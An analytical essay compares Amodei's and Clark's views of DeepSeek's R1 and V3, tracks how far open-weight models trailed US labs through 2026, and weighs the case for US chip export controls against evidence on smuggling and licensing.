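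The two Anthropic founders' assessments differ largely because they were discussing different models. Clark was writing about R1 when he said it "challenges the notion" of a significant Western lead, and Amodei was writing about V3 when he gave his figure of 7 to 10 months. Amodei accepted that R1 had similar results to o1. Neither assessment covers the most advanced work inside American labs. OpenAI had already announced o3, and in *On DeepSeek's r1* Mowshowitz placed R1 further behind o3 than behind o1.

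Amodei and Clark disagreed about which model deserved the attention. Amodei called V3 "the real innovation", for its handling of memory and its very aggressive use of mixture of experts, and found R1 "much less interesting" as engineering. Clark, who had praised the same kind of work in V2, thought the most underrated part of the release was the recipe for turning other models into reasoning models. Yet they agreed that R1 had been easy to make. Amodei thought that producing it from V3 was "probably very cheap", and Clark remarked that "none of this is that complicated". An easy method is a minor engineering achievement, but it matters a great deal for proliferation because many others can use it.

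One reader in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, objected that he never mentions R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. The reader considered it arguably DeepSeek's most important result and wondered whether the big labs already knew that this training would work. Amodei did write that Anthropic and others had found this type of training effective, so the result may not have been news to him. His phrase "much less interesting" is an insider's judgment, since the result was news to researchers outside those companies.

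### Kimi k1.5 and the crossover point

Amodei argued that R1 came close to o1 because reasoning training was new. Every company was still near the bottom of the scaling curve, he said, so any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model for little money. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

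Five days later, in *Import AI 398*, Clark made nearly the same argument with a second Chinese example, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. Unlike R1, Kimi k1.5 was not open-weight, and Moonshot gave fewer details of its training. Clark compared the scores on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), AIME 2024, and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems).

| Model | MMLU | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
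| Kimi k1.5 | 87.4 | 77.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.8 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 91.8 | 79.2 | 67.2 |

Kimi is last on all three, but by less than five points each time, and it trails R1 on AIME by the equivalent of less than one problem out of 30. Clark guessed that it was marginally weaker than R1, but said this was mostly intuition. He concluded that several Chinese teams were competent at the new kind of training, and that the start of a new paradigm would be a lot more competitive "for a while". Like Amodei, he expected computing power to matter more later.

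Benzinga reports that on a panel at the Hill and Valley Forum that spring, Clark called the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" and said its model looked "six to eight months behind" the leading American systems. This is more than the four months between o1-preview and R1, but a model falls further behind the longer it goes without an update. By the end of April 2025, o1-preview was seven and a half months old, so Raschka's method would give about the same estimate as Clark's for that date.

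He also said that Anthropic had run its own national-security tests on the model and found it "significantly behind" Claude. Benzinga gives no scores, and Anthropic was judging a competitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not compete with DeepSeek, also found that leading open-weight models were behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

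### The lag in late 2026

By December 2026 Moonshot had the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that it matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In cybersecurity the lag was about twice as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from tests of hacking skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a score of 160 for the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come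 from only a few tests. AISI's own tests, on slightly older open models including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

Raschka's three-month figure is more useful for a business choosing a general-purpose model, and the cybersecurity figure for a government worried about attacks. The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag, across 17 benchmarks, of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

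The crossover point has lasted longer than Amodei expected. On the private and public benchmarks together, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, as he would have predicted. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of only four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released, closer than R1 was. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits R1's success to a quick switch to reasoning models, and K3's to steady work on data, algorithms and other known ingredients. If that is right, the newness of the method cannot explain why K3 came so close.

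## Did DeepSeek weaken the case for export controls?

Amodei wrote his essay to answer people who thought DeepSeek had discredited the chip restrictions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published an argument for that view on the same day, 29 January 2025.

### The case that it did

Brookings argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies could buy all the chips they could afford, so they had little reason to use them sparingly. DeepSeek's access to chips was restricted, so its engineers worked on training methods that need less computation. Brookings thought China would inevitably learn to make leading chips of its own, and would then have both the hardware and the better methods. Broad controls also reduced American companies' sales abroad, and Chinese companies could get around them by buying chips on the black market or renting them from data centers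 in other countries.

The point about scarcity has some merit. Nvidia had reduced the speed at which H800 chips exchange data, and developers soon found ways to work around that limit in training. In October, Phenomenal World (2025) still judged that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

But having fewer chips is not necessarily an advantage. In their commentary for RAND, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied that efficiency improves everywhere. Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A shortage of chips also means fewer experiments. If a shortage helped innovation, they wrote, startups with little computing power would lead the field instead of companies that had spent over $500 million on chips.

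They also thought V3 was a poor test of the controls. The controls initially allowed the H800, which was about as good as the banned H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. The government noticed this mistake within a month, according to RAND, but took another year to correct it. The H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the later H20.

Heim and Sihao Huang also point out that more efficient training both lets a small developer reach an existing level of ability (the "access effect") and lets a large developer build something better (the "performance effect"). Suppose one company has 100,000 chips, another has 10,000, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do. The smaller company can now do what used to take 20,000 chips and the larger one what used to take 200,000, so the ratio is still ten to one. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them too.

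### Amodei's premises

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. His argument runs:

1. Companies spend efficiency gains on better models, so cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
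3. Several American companies will have that many chips. China's own chips will not be competitive by then, so it would need American ones.
4. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting them.

Amodei concluded that the controls would largely determine which of two outcomes occurred. In a "bipolar" world, the United States and China would both have such AI. He feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead in everything. In a "unipolar" world, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

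The argument depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but called this almost irrelevant because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects such powerful AI in the 2040s could accept everything else he wrote and still side with Brookings. Mowshowitz supported the controls but questioned the picture of two blocs. He thought the main contest might be among several companies, with no guarantee that the American ones would act together or under their government's direction.

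### DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips

Amodei also had to explain how DeepSeek got its chips. He relied on a SemiAnalysis report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which DeepSeek had not confirmed. In earlier interviews he had called them all H100s, and he corrected this in a footnote.

| Chip | Could Nvidia sell it to China? | Amodei's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (about 10,000) | Never | Smuggling, or a front company in another country |
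| H800 | Until October 2023 | Shipped before the ban |
| H20 | Yes, in January 2025 | Legal purchase, though he wanted a ban |

He took this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. He wrote that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. A country can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion is hard and hiding $100 billion is harder. At his price of about $1 billion for 50,000 chips, a million chips would cost $20 billion.

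The mixture of chips is weaker evidence than Amodei suggests, because the H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's work. Amodei himself wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. That supports his argument against Brookings, since a company with plenty of chips was not innovating out of scarcity, but it also means the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much. He expected the gap to widen with the next generation of chips.

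### Liang Wenfeng on the embargo

RAND, like Heim and Huang, cites an earlier remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." The remark counts against Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was hardly constrained, but it supports the export controls he favors, because the head of the company was describing them as his biggest problem.

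More evidence of the same kind came in August 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek had struggled to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. The two companies had more success running models on the chips.

Liang apparently went into more detail in 2026. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a PDF that circulated in China purported to record a four-hour meeting from DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, which closed in May. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, called the comments only "widely attributed" to him and reported that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round days after the comments spread.

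*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang put China 6 to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Liang said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could offer him 16,000, or 8 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years.

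Liang also put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. This helps check the 50,000-chip figure. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s in early 2025, its total for training was equivalent to about 16,000 H100s if the other 40,000 chips were all H20s, and close to 50,000 if they were all H800s. Liang's number suggests that the true total was near the bottom of that range or below it, so Amodei probably overestimated DeepSeek's computing power.

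The remarks also cast doubt on the idea that chips were the only problem. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek couldn't have paid for a model at the largest scale even with all its new funding. And a founder talking to investors would rather blame a shortage of chips than a shortage of talent. Salesmanship is a less likely explanation for another of Liang's remarks, reported in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, that DeepSeek needed Huawei less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

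### Clark on compute

Clark addressed this question only in a parenthetical remark in issue 398, where he said he thought the response to DeepSeek was a bit overhyped because "compute still matters". He called R1 impressive but expected Western labs to train very significant models on the computing power that export controls denied to China. Amodei made the same argument but also discussed geopolitics.

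The same issue leads with a result that makes computing power harder to regulate. The chips in a large training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one building. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of chips train independently and combine their work at intervals. In a new version, Streaming DiLoCo, the groups share only part of the model at a time, keep training while they share it, and compress the data to four bits per number. This cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with almost no loss of quality.

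Clark pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by monitoring large data centers. He imagined a thousand models being trained across scattered computers, "below the waterline" of the monitoring systems. DeepMind's tests of this kind of distributed training were far from that. It trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and simulated training for models of up to 100 billion, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion.

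Distributed training weakens monitoring much more than it weakens limits on sales, because a developer still needs just as many chips but can spread them across several sites. It does help smugglers, who could use several small stocks of chips to train one model.

The parenthesis is harder to reconcile with issue 397, where Clark judged that R1 had made controls on computing power "moot". The two positions are consistent if "moot" applies only to abilities that someone has already released. A shortage of chips can still delay the next advance and limit how widely a country can run its models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* made the same distinction in early 2025, finding that DeepSeek had not changed the demand for computing power but had broken a barrier to the spread of open models.

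Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their computing power on running models for customers. Two Chinese releases in 2026 support this estimate. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that supply would stay tight until Huawei could deliver more hardware, according to Invezz's *Huawei Ascend 950 chip demand surges after DeepSeek V4 launch* (2026). In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 because demand was straining its chips, as Transformer reported. Both are open-weight models, so people elsewhere could run them on their own hardware while DeepSeek and Moonshot were short of chips.

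Much of Clark's original argument still holds if the two positions are reconciled this way. Once a model's weights are public, chip controls do nothing to prevent harms that need only one copy of it, such as one person asking for help with a weapon. The controls matter more for uses such as mass surveillance, which need many copies running at once. Heim and Huang accepted that AI abilities would spread regardless and that the controls only give governments time to prepare.

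Amodei was less interested in this problem. He told ChinaTalk that open weights were mostly "a red herring", and that he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had only sold access to its models. His view is reasonable if the question is which country leads, but it leaves out the people Clark was writing about, who can now have a reasoning model without being leaders in AI.

### Self-interest, safety and the race

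Critics have noticed that Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors can't buy chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized the choice as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. In July 2026, the investor David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Nearly 200 companies also warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would favor Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's essay doesn't propose such a ban, but his company's stake is a good reason to read it skeptically.

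There is self-interest on both sides. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which disclosed this under its article and said the donations had not influenced the article. The best evidence that chips matter comes from Liang, who had good reason to want the controls lifted.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay, all about exports, and none of "safety" or "alignment". He found this strange from the head of a company founded to make AI safe. Mowshowitz went further and read the essay as a call to race toward AI that improves itself.

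Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that if the two countries are level, neither can risk slowing down, however worried it is. A country two years ahead, he said, could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. It could get ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and he argued that holding the rival back leaves more time for safety work. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

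This is a better argument than anything on the subject in the essay, but it has two problems. In the essay, Amodei hoped that the leading side would use its AI to build better AI and make its lead permanent. A country that slows down for safety gives up some of that advantage, and he doesn't say how it should choose between the two. The lead is also much shorter than the two years Amodei wanted. Raschka's figure is three months, so a six-month pause by the American companies would more than use it up, and even Liang's highest estimate is only 18 months.

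### Chip sales and smuggling since January 2025

Amodei's policy also depended on Washington continuing to tighten the rules, which Washington did not do. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, as Amodei had asked, but that summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again. It also abandoned the worldwide licensing system that Biden had announced in January.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began to judge applications case by case. The conditions include enough supply for American customers, security procedures at the buyer, and independent testing in the United States.

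Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending China's permission to enter. That is about 30 times DeepSeek's entire computing power, by Liang's count. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them.

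Amodei had written that only American export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, but in late 2026 the Chinese government was itself keeping out more than half a million. This also counts against the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology, since Beijing turned down most of them. Years of restrictions may have led it to refuse them, as Brookings would expect.

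In a 2026 paper, Anthropic still called the controls "incredibly successful" and said Chinese labs stayed close through talent, loopholes and distillation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, an analysis cited in the paper put Huawei's total computing output for 2026 at 4 percent of Nvidia's, which supports Amodei's doubts about Chinese chips. But the claim that the controls work is hard to test, because Anthropic credits them when Chinese labs fall behind and blames loopholes when the labs keep up.

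The loopholes were large. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. In 2025 Amodei had been less worried about rented chips, because the owner can cut off access at once. But he added that the customer keeps any model it has already trained, and K3 may be an example.

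On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China this way, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them, and said no company could stop smuggling alone.

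Senators pressed Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) explains that suppliers needed no license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Investigators have not established how many of its chips went to China, and Huang said he had not believed it was diverting any. Still, Megaspeed shows a gap in Amodei's reasoning about scale. He was probably right that nobody can hide $10 billion of chips in suitcases, but a company registered in a country like Singapore may be able to buy that many openly.

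In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and barred Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips that they are not allowed to buy. McGuire welcomed these rules but noted that American law still lets suppliers sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed.
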